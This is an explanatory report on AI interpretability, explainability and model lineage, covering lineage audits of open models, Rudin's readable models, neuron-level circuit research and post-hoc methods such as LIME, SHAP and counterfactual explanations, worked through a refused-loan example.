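# Interpretability, Explainability and the Auditability of Model Lineage in AI

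## How models are made and what people ask about them

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that scores loan applications, reads X-rays or writes text relies on a model, a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. People who want to hold such a system to account ask how the model computes its outputs, what reasons anyone can give for a particular output, and what data and earlier models went into making it. Researchers study the first question as interpretability, the second as explainability and the third as lineage. Writers often use these terms interchangeably or call all of them "transparency", which makes it easy to miss that a good answer to one question can leave the other two unanswered.

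### What a model is

The simplest useful model is a weighted sum, which Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, write like this:

*y = a₀ + k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + kₙxₙ*

Each *x* is a fact about the case, such as an applicant's income or debts. Each *k* is a fixed number that sets how much that fact counts and in which direction, and *a₀* is a starting value. These fixed numbers are the model's parameters, called weights in most of the models that follow. A person could choose them by hand, but in machine learning a computer finds them through training, also called fitting. It tries the function on past examples, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error.

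Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define a model as any fixed function *f_θ(x)* that makes a prediction from an input *x*, with parameters *θ* already fitted to data. Newton's law of gravity, which has one parameter to fit, is a model under this definition, and so is a commercial language model with billions. They hold that the two differ only in size, but that difference makes the language model's working much harder to follow. A student can see how an orbit changes when gravity gets stronger, but nobody can do the equivalent for a billion parameters at once.

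Most current AI systems use neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, which sets its strength. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, training adjusts these weights whenever the model makes mistakes, and the network comes to respond to patterns that no programmer specified. In an image model, the early layers may pick out edges and the later ones faces. A language model gets its weights by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text.

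Developers don't write a language model's rules by hand, mainly because, as Gambhir and colleagues point out, the precise structure of language is unknown and highly complex. Instead, they choose a very flexible function and let the data shape it. McCulloch and Pitts set every connection by hand in the first artificial neural networks, which they designed to compute logical functions, and a reader could see how the networks worked. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) returns to this practice, except that an AI agent reads a task description and writes the network's weights directly in code. The researchers then check that a short text description is enough to rebuild a network that performs about as well. So far this has worked on fairly simple algorithmic and language tasks and on predicting brain recordings, so it is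 a small exception to the rule that data set the weights.

The makers of a large model can print out every number in it and still not know what they do together. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) contrasts frontier models with a small network trained on modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock). Researchers reverse-engineered what the small network had learned. No one has done this for a whole frontier model, although people can inspect parts of one.

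### Two kinds of black box

People call a model a black box when they cannot understand how it works. Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the model may be too complicated for any human to understand, or its owner may keep it secret.

Rudin's main example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again after release. It uses more than 130 factors. The company does not publish the formula, but she infers from its documentation that the model would be perfectly interpretable if it did. Experts designed the model from surveys rather than with a standard machine-learning algorithm. She compares it with a model simple enough for anyone to read. That model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior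 offences, or has more than three prior offences at any age. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. An algorithm learned these three rules from data, and their error rates were similar to those of COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida.

Secrecy and complexity call for different remedies. A court order or a change of policy can quickly open a secret model to inspection, but publishing a complicated model leaves it about as opaque as before. Gambhir and colleagues compare a large neural network to a pseudo-random number generator, whose code can be inspected and whose output can be predicted in principle but not in practice. Many commercial language models are both secret and complicated, so outsiders have no access to the weights and would struggle to understand them even if they did.

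### How one model comes from another

Training a model from scratch, or pre-training, is expensive. Developers collect and clean text, images or other data, then run the adjustment process over billions or trillions of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the time at weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of US dollars. The result is a base model with broad abilities that is not specialised for any particular task. Because of the cost, most organisations start from a model that someone else has trained.

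The most common way to build on an existing model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on new data. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. The weights usually change only a little, and the new model keeps most of the original's abilities, possibly including some that its new owner does not know about.

Distillation trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an example. The Chinese company DeepSeek built R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning, on its earlier base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. It then used R1 to assemble about 800,000 samples and fine-tuned smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on them. Each student therefore has two lines of descent. Its starting weights come from Qwen or Llama, and its reasoning style comes from R1, even though none of R1's weights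 were copied into it.

Merging produces a new model without further training. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes how a developer combines the weights of several models into one, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number. Averaging two separately trained networks typically produces a useless model, because the order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units along with all their connections leaves the network's function unchanged, so the fifth unit in one network may have nothing to do with the fifth unit in another. Models fine-tuned from the same parent keep the parent's arrangement, and their weights stay close enough for an average to work. A merged model therefore has at least two parents, which were usually fine-tuned from the same model.

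These steps can be applied one after another, producing generations of models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. One IBM language model, Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants over five generations. Some were fine-tuned versions, and many were quantized copies, which store the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper machines. On average, a parent's model card (the page that describes a model and its uses) was roughly twice as long as its child's.

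These family trees leave out most of a model's ancestry, because they record only which model's weights a developer started from. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) used an AI agent to trace everything mentioned in the public documents of four model releases, including the models that wrote, filtered or converted the training data. Of 1,654 links they verified, only 28 involved one model's weights passing to another, while 350 involved a model or dataset shaping training data. The longest chains had eight steps.

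One of those chains leads to SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face. Its developers trained it partly on FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages selected by a classifier that had been trained on quality ratings from Meta's Llama 3. SmolLM3's model card does not list Llama as a source. In several other cases, the original developers had not known of the links that Adhikesaven and colleagues found. The method can trace only documented links, so the true ancestry is probably longer.

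### A refused loan

Suppose a lender uses a model to score loan applications. Someone with a low income and high debts applies and scores below the lender's cut-off, so the lender refuses the loan. The applicant asks why. An engineer who maintains the model for the lender asks how it computed the score. A regulator asks what data the developers trained the model on and which earlier model they built it from.

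The applicant needs a short, usable answer. "Your debts are too high for your income" might be enough, or a statement like Rudin's example that the applicant would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. The engineer needs the weights and the order of operations. The regulator needs records and a way to check them, which neither of the other answers provides.

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit standing as insufficient. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that she has a right to an explanation that lets her understand and challenge the decision (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over the algorithm does not satisfy this right, according to *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, a summary from SCL, a British society for technology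 law. It could be appropriate, however, to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

American law requires a lender that refuses credit to state its "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) cites the official interpretation that the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice that lists income and debts can therefore be lawful and tell an engineer almost nothing. But if the lender uses a scoring system, the reasons must relate to factors that the system actually scored, so answering the applicant still requires someone to know facts about the model.

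An engineer can understand how a model works without being able to answer the regulator's question about how it was made. Suppose the lender's model is a weighted sum with six terms, and the analyst who fitted it left years ago without keeping the data. Although anyone can recompute a score by hand, the lender can't tell the regulator whose repayment records were used to set the weights, or whether those records covered people like the applicant.

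If the lender instead builds on Olmo 3, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, the regulator can read about its training data and trace hundreds of upstream models and datasets. Adhikesaven and colleagues class Olmo 3 among the fully open efforts. The engineer is no better off, because Olmo 3 is a large neural network, a class of model that Gambhir and colleagues rate as "barely interpretable". The two versions of the lender's system show why Gambhir and colleagues treat documentation and openness as separate from whether anyone can follow a model's mechanism.

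Records are usually missing for openly shared models. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that, of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, 29.6% had a base model listed in their metadata and 7.1% had a training dataset listed. Most of these models are obscure uploads (fewer than one in twelve had at least one "like"), so the figures probably reflect hobbyists' practices more than lenders'. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) measured downloads instead, which are closer to actual use. The share of downloads going to models whose developers disclosed available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% by 2025.

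Some of the missing information can be found by looking up a model's parent. *ES-Trace* (2026), an audit of models that write computer code, examined six instruction-tuned models (models fine-tuned to follow requests) whose documentation named at least one dataset. Five listed only the data from the later stages of training. For four of those five, the audit found the original training data by following the link to the parent model. A regulator who read only the four models' own pages would have missed it.

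### What the three words mean

From here on, interpretability means the degree to which people can understand how a model computes its outputs. Explainability is the ability to give a person an understandable account, after the fact, of why a system produced an output. A model's lineage is all the datasets, earlier models, processing steps and decisions that went into making it. In the loan case, the engineer wants interpretability, the applicant wants explainability and the regulator wants to know the model's lineage.

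These definitions are not settled. Mumuni and Mumuni note that there is no consensus on exact definitions of interpretability and explainability, and they use the words interchangeably. Gambhir and colleagues define interpretability much as this report does, but they define explainability as the ability to connect a model to existing knowledge in a scientific field. By their definition, a model that nobody can interpret cannot be explainable. As this report uses the word, such a model can still be explainable, because the lender's staff could change the debt figure, run the model again and tell the applicant what difference it made, without anyone having looked inside. Official documents are even less consistent. Some standards and laws swap the two words' meanings, so a lender that promises an "interpretable" system may be promising either the applicant's kind of answer or the engineer's.

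## Interpretability as understanding how a model computes

Engineers can understand how a model computes to different degrees. One engineer can work through every step of a model's calculation. Another knows what each part of the model represents but can't keep the whole model in mind. A third knows only that the training procedure reliably finds a good fit. Lipton (2016) found in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that many papers called their models interpretable without defining the term, and argued that it covers several separate ideas.

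Lipton first distinguishes transparency ("how does the model work?") from post-hoc explanation ("what else can the model tell me?"). The lender's engineer wants transparency, and the refused applicant wants a post-hoc explanation. Lipton then divides transparency into simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency. A model can meet one of these criteria and fail another, as three examples show: the short rule list that predicts rearrest from age and prior offences, a weighted sum of 500 variables, and a large neural network.

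### Three tests of transparency

A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Anyone can do this with the rule list in a few seconds. The weighted sum takes 500 multiplications, which a patient person could do with a calculator, though nobody could keep all 500 weights in view at once. Nobody could work through the neural network in reasonable time. Lipton stresses that size matters more than the type of model, since a very long rule list can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, are hard to classify. A tree with 20 questions per case can have over a million endpoints, so a person could check any single prediction but not survey the whole model.

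Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. The rule list meets this requirement too, and the weighted sum does much better than before, because each weight is the amount by which one variable raises or lowers the score. But the weighted sum meets the requirement only if its variables are meaningful, which rules out anonymised or heavily processed ones. Even a readable weight can mislead. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. In a neural network, a single weight has no meaning by itself, and researchers have debated for years whether a single unit has one.

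Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution. CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), the algorithm that produced the rearrest rules, offers a similar guarantee. Neural networks come with no guarantee that training will work on a new problem. This test has the least to do with understanding how a model computes its outputs, because an engineer could prove that the 500-variable model is the best possible fit without being any better able to follow how it scores an applicant.

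*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) sorts sixteen "interpretable" methods by these categories. It classes decision trees as simulatable, linear models as decomposable, and the nearest-neighbour method, which predicts from the most similar past cases, as only algorithmically transparent. A lender that buys an "interpretable" model could be getting a model of any of these three kinds.

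### Models built to be read

Rudin defines an interpretable model by how a developer builds it, with the model "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or consistent with what people already know about the subject. One common constraint is to allow only a few variables, because people can handle about seven things at once. Another is to fix the direction of an effect, so that an extra missed payment can never improve a credit score. Constraints differ a lot in strength. The rule about missed payments would leave most of a large model as opaque as before, whereas a reader can see everything in the three rearrest rules.

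Rudin rejects as a myth the belief, common among researchers, that such constraints reduce accuracy, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns. Her best-known evidence is that the three CORELS rules are as accurate as COMPAS. She adds that simple and complicated methods are also about equally accurate when researchers define reoffending in other ways or look at other types of crime.

Credit scoring provides another test. The American scoring company FICO ran a public competition to predict which borrowers would default. Entrants were supposed to build a black box and then explain it, according to INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a professional society's report of a talk by Rudin. The data covered about 10,000 loan applicants and 23 factors, such as the age of the oldest account and the share of available credit in use. Rudin's team ignored the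 instruction and entered a model with two readable layers. Ten small models each produce a partial score, and a final model combines the ten scores. Rudin, in *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, a set of slides, gives these results:

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model (Rudin's team) | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Best black box on each measure | 73% (boosted decision trees) | 0.80 (neural network) |
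| Six-question model (IBM, first prize) | 71.8% | 0.62 |

Accuracy, the share of applicants the model classifies correctly, depends on where the lender sets the cut-off, but the AUC ("area under the curve") does not. The AUC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen applicant who defaulted as a greater risk than a randomly chosen applicant who repaid. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Rudin's model ranks about four in five such pairs correctly.

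A gap of 0.8 percentage points on this much data is best treated as a tie, and the figures come from one of the competitors. A tie is still enough to support Rudin's claim that the readable model loses nothing. Not every short model does as well. IBM's entry was only two points less accurate than the others, but it ranked applicants much less well.

Being able to read a model can also help people improve it. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using repair tickets and cable records that went back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. When the team used readable models, the power company's engineers could spot errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and fixing those raised accuracy more than changing the algorithm did. A short model also gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. Staff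 enter 137 factors by hand for each COMPAS survey, and at an error rate of 1% per entry, three surveys in four would contain at least one wrong value. Rudin's slides cite the case of Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated score.

Readable models may take more work to build. Across 216 datasets, Billa and colleagues found that methods which search for the smallest possible model took significantly longer to train. They also found no stable ranking among methods for yes-or-no predictions, so a developer has to try several. Their study mainly compares readable methods with one another, so it doesn't settle whether black boxes would have done better.

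### Why a good simple model often exists

Rudin's explanation for these ties builds on the statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 observation that many different functions often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. He also thought that accurate models usually had to be complicated. Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that these two views conflict, because if a great many models are about equally good, some of them are likely to be simple.

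The argument starts with noise in the data. Suppose two loan applicants have identical records, but one later loses her job and defaults while the other repays. No model that uses only these records can predict both outcomes correctly, so every model faces the same limit on accuracy. A very flexible model will also fit chance events like this one and do worse on new applicants. Developers respond by using only less flexible models, and a larger fraction of those perform about equally well.

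The rest of the argument treats every possible model as a point in a space where models that give similar outputs lie close together. If the set of good models is large, it contains balls, each made up of all the models within some distance of a central one. A ball centred on a model with a wiggly curve also contains models with smoother curves that run close to it. If the ball is big enough, one of those models will be simple enough to interpret.

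This makes it likely that a good simple model exists, but someone still has to find it. Breiman's 1984 method for building decision trees used rules of thumb to choose its questions, and he took its middling accuracy as a limit on trees in general. Rudin replies that the limits came from the method and the computers of the time. Current algorithms find small, accurate trees within minutes and can list all the good ones for a dataset.

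Images don't meet the argument's first condition, because they contain little noise of this kind. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so a model can get nearly every case right, and large neural networks are far more accurate than simple functions. Even a short formula over pixels would also fail the test of decomposability, because a single pixel has no meaning on its own, unlike an input such as "months since last missed payment".

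Rudin puts language in the same class as images. That classification suits tasks with one right answer better than next-token prediction, which is noisy and allows many possible continuations. For language models, the bigger obstacle is probably the argument's other condition, that simple functions can come close to the complicated ones. Nobody has found a short, readable function that comes close to what a large language model computes.

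Some image models can still be made partly readable. The INFORMS report describes a black box that predicted breast cancer years ahead from mammograms. Rudin's team found that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breast, which doctors had not recognised as a warning sign. They then built a much simpler model that compares the two sides explicitly, performs nearly as well and shows where the difference is. This worked because most of the predictive information was in that one comparison. A general-purpose language model can't be simplified in this way, so researchers who want to know how it works have to study the internal workings of the trained network.

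### Taking a trained network apart

Mechanistic interpretability is research that reverse-engineers the internal computations of trained neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern work to visualisations of image networks in 2014 and to a 2020 research programme that described networks as "circuits" of connected, understandable parts.

Researchers pick out components of the network, propose what each one computes, and then test each proposal by switching the component off or changing its value. If the proposal is right, the output should change as predicted. Without this test, researchers might find that a component carries some information and wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

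The obvious components are neurons. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, alternates between attention blocks, which move information between tokens (words or parts of words), and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, which process the information at each token separately. The neurons are the hidden units of the MLP blocks. For each token, a neuron computes one number, its activation, multiplies a fixed pattern by that number, and adds the result to a running total that later layers use.

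For several years most researchers avoided studying individual neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons uses each neuron to represent several concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the first network's activity as a longer list of "features" that mixed unrelated concepts less, and studied those instead. The second network only approximates the first network's activity, so some of that activity always remains unexplained.

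### How a model matches verbs to subjects

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) returned to neurons as the unit of analysis. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, chooses between singular and plural verbs. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". Harder sentences put another noun between the subject and its verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete".

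The researchers measured the model's preference as the gap between its scores for the right and the wrong verb form. Call this gap *m*. For each of four sentence patterns they took 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, and gave every neuron a score:

*score = (activation on the original − activation on the altered sentence) × (change in m per unit of activation)*

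If a neuron's activation is 3 for "parents" and 1 for "parent", and each unit of activation adds 0.2 to the gap, its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. The researchers estimated the effect per unit of activation using a simplified version of the model in which they froze the non-linear steps. They ran the later tests on the original model.

They kept the highest-scoring neurons, which they call the circuit, and set all the others to their average activation. A neuron held at its average contributes its usual amount but no longer carries information about the sentence at hand. Then they checked the result on 40 new pairs for each pattern, using two ratios:

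*faithfulness = (m with only the circuit working − m with no neurons working) / (m of the full model − m with no neurons working)*

*completeness = (m with everything except the circuit working − m with no neurons working) / (m of the full model − m with no neurons working)*

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it reproduces the whole preference by itself, and a completeness of 0, because none of the preference remains without it. A low completeness score is therefore good. In a model with roughly 459,000 neurons, a circuit of about 200 came close to perfect on both ratios. Earlier studies missed such small circuits partly because they looked at the combined output of each MLP block, an approach that needs about 100 times as many components for the same result.

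So the circuit accounts for nearly all of the preference, but only for one narrow skill in four sentence patterns. The attention blocks also kept working throughout, so the 200 neurons are not the entire mechanism. The ratios show which neurons matter, but not what any of them does. In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues asked a version of the model for the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small groups of neurons for the intermediate steps, such as getting from the city to its state. Changing those neurons' activations changed the answer, which is good evidence that the model takes the intermediate step even when it doesn't write that step down.

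### Neurons with one main job

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons had been understandable all along. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of poles have one main function and another 7% have two related ones. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

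Cammarata thinks much of the apparent muddle comes from neurons that start responding to related things as they learn. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A reader who saw only the first and last stages would call them unrelated. The 90% figure therefore depends heavily on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges, and he presents it as a rough number from preliminary audits.

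His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested the idea in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does in another Qwen model. In a fairly easy test, a judge model used only the description to distinguish passages that made a neuron fire from random text, with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its activations with guesses based on the description. This repaired 73% of the recoverable damage, though only where the neuron was strongly active. They also report that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

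Work at Anthropic suggests the same. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by what activates it, the neuron seems to respond to unrelated concepts, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases. Single facts are still spread over many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

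These results bear on decomposability much more than on simulatability. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the part of the model they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Within each family of dense models (those that use all their neurons on every token), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. A person reading one neuron a second would need more than three days to get through the larger set for a single token. The group plans its own test of the 90% estimate but had not published it by late November. As testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets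 Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, no one outside the leading companies knows whether the findings apply to those companies' unpublished designs.

Two of the largest research teams have stopped treating a complete account of a model as their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a joint post from December 2025, Smith describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems it could help solve directly. Anthropic's team has made a similar change and now prioritizes work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less.

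Partial understanding is already useful for some of this work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that steering a model's behaviour through individual neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and that these neurons helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in fine-tuned models. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

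### Same outputs, same steps

An explanation of how a model works can be right about the outputs but wrong about the steps. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) therefore distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which requires an explanation to produce the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires its steps to match the model's. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) defines this second requirement precisely. For inputs from a given distribution, the intermediate values *sᵢ* that the explanation gives for each layer *i* must closely match the model's activations *xᵢ* at that layer. Explanatory faithfulness is therefore a matter of degree, and an explanation can be faithful in this sense for one set of inputs but not for another.

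Suppose a program adds the whole numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time, and someone explains it with the formula *n(n + 1)/2*. The explanation is behaviourally faithful because the formula and the program give the same answer for every *n*, such as 5,050 for *n* = 100. But it misdescribes how the program works. The program computes the running totals 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, while the formula multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. An engineer who relied on the formula would not foresee that the program slows down as *n* grows.

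The problem doesn't arise with a rule list, because the model is its own explanation, but it does with a neural network, even in careful work. Arora and colleagues measured "faithfulness" by comparing verb preferences, so their measure is behavioural. To check a description of the model's steps, researchers have to intervene on those steps, as they did in the experiment with cities and states. Gauderis and colleagues add that layers may be the wrong units to compare, because one computation can span several. They propose a stricter standard that requires an explanation to be detailed enough to rebuild each component it covers to within a set tolerance.

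The difference matters when someone accuses a model of discrimination. Rudin describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, but not race. Because both factors are correlated with race in the data, a second model that does use race could match the first one's predictions fairly well. Someone who used the second model to explain the first would wrongly conclude that the first rates a person as high-risk because he is black. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS could give black defendants higher scores on average without using race, by using factors correlated with it. An investigator would need COMPAS's secret formula to find out whether race is one of its inputs.

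## Explainability as an account given after the fact

As the loan case showed, a lender can explain a refusal without looking inside its model, by changing something in the application and running the model again. This is a simple post-hoc explanation, which explains an output using a separate method instead of following the model's computation. Most such methods explain one output at a time. They differ in what they change and how they summarise the results, so two methods can give the same applicant different reasons.

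### Simple stand-ins for a complicated model

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a small, readable model to the black box's behaviour around a single case. Researchers call this small model a local surrogate. To explain how a black box classified a message, LIME follows these steps:

1. List the words in the message, each of which can be present or absent.
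2. Make thousands of copies, each with a random selection of words missing.
3. Run the black box on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum to the outputs, using only a few words (ten, say).

For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words. In symbols, it looks for the surrogate *g* that minimises

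*Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)*

Here *f(z)* is the black box's output for copy *z*, *π(z)* is the weight of that copy, and *Ω(g)* is a penalty that keeps the surrogate short.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that was 94% accurate at telling newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On a fresh collection of web pages about the two subjects, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time.

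The method's inventors point out its limits. If the black box behaves very unevenly even close to the case, no weighted sum will describe it well. And no selection of patches can explain a classifier that labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tint.

Saliency maps apply a similar idea to images, but they use the slope of the model's score instead of altered copies. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) compute how much a very slight change to each pixel would affect the score for a class such as "dog". They ignore the sign, take the largest value across the colour channels, and draw the result as a picture that is bright where a small change would affect the score most. The calculation takes a single backward pass through the network, the same procedure used in training to work out how to adjust the weights.

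A saliency map should depend on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tests for this by replacing the network's weights with random numbers, either all at once or layer by layer, and comparing the maps before and after. In one of its examples, reprinted in Leblanc's *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023), two networks produced similar maps of handwritten digits, although one had trained on random labels and could not have learned to recognise digits.

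*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the outcome depends on the images. It used constructed images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, two basic gradient methods highlighted the right object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. An image of a single digit is probably a poor test, because it contains little else that even a random network's map could outline.

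### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), from game theory. A Shapley value is a way of dividing a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. In SHAP the players are the features (the facts about a case), and the payoff is the difference between the model's output and a baseline. The value of feature *i* is

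*φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]*

*F* is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out *i*. The second bracket is the change in the output when feature *i* joins the group. The first bracket is the weight of that change, which equals the probability that exactly the members of *S* come before *i* when the features are added one at a time in a random order. So a Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over all possible orders.

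Lundberg and Lee show that only Shapley values meet three conditions at once: the values add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's value never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. With its usual settings, LIME violates at least one of them.

The formula is hard to apply because the number of groups doubles with every feature and passes a million at 20, so software usually estimates the values from a sample or uses shortcuts for particular types of model. Most models also can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills the gap with an average over other cases, often assuming that the features are independent, which is doubtful for income and debts.

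### One explanation for two models

Suppose two lenders refuse the same applicant, who has a low income and high debts. One lender's model refuses people only if they have both problems (the AND model). The other refuses anyone who has either (the OR model). Writing 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, the models behave like this:

| Applicant's problems | AND model | OR model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
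| Low income only | 0 | 1 |
| High debts only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Take an applicant with neither problem as the baseline. Two features can come in only two orders, so each contribution gets a weight of ½. The Shapley value of low income is then

*AND model: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.5*

*OR model: ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.5*

High debts also get 0.5 in both cases, because the two features are interchangeable. Both lenders therefore tell the applicant that income and debts contributed equally. But the applicant needs different advice in each case. Under the AND model, either clearing the debts or earning more would reverse the refusal, while under the OR model an applicant who only cleared the debts would be refused again. Low income changes the outcome only when it is added second under the AND model, and only when it is added first under the OR model, and averaging over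 the orders hides this difference.

A different baseline changes the numbers. Suppose a fifth of all applicants have a low income, a fifth have high debts, and the two are independent. If SHAP fills in missing features from this population, each feature gets 0.48 under the AND model and 0.32 under the OR model. An analyst with both sets of values could tell the models apart, but the applicant sees only one set and would still learn only that the two problems count equally.

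A local surrogate can run into the same trouble. If it weights all four rows of the table equally, it assigns 0.5 to each problem under both models. Its estimates for this applicant are then 0.75 under the AND model and 1.25 under the OR model, although both models output 1. If it puts nearly all the weight on the applicant and the two nearest rows, the values assigned to each problem approach 1 under the AND model and 0 under the OR model. These values distinguish the two models, but an applicant given zeros could conclude that neither income nor debts had anything to do with the refusal.

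### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to a different result, would serve this applicant better. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of someone who earns £30,000, is refused a loan and learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. Our applicant would learn that fixing either problem is enough under the AND model, but that both must be fixed under the OR model.

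To find a counterfactual, a computer holds the model's weights fixed and searches for an altered case *x′* that minimises

*λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)*

The first term measures how far the model's output for the altered case is from the desired output *y′*, and the second measures how far the altered case is from the real one, *x*. The computer raises *λ* until the output is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread in the data and adding up the results. This usually produces an altered case that differs from *x* in only one or two features.

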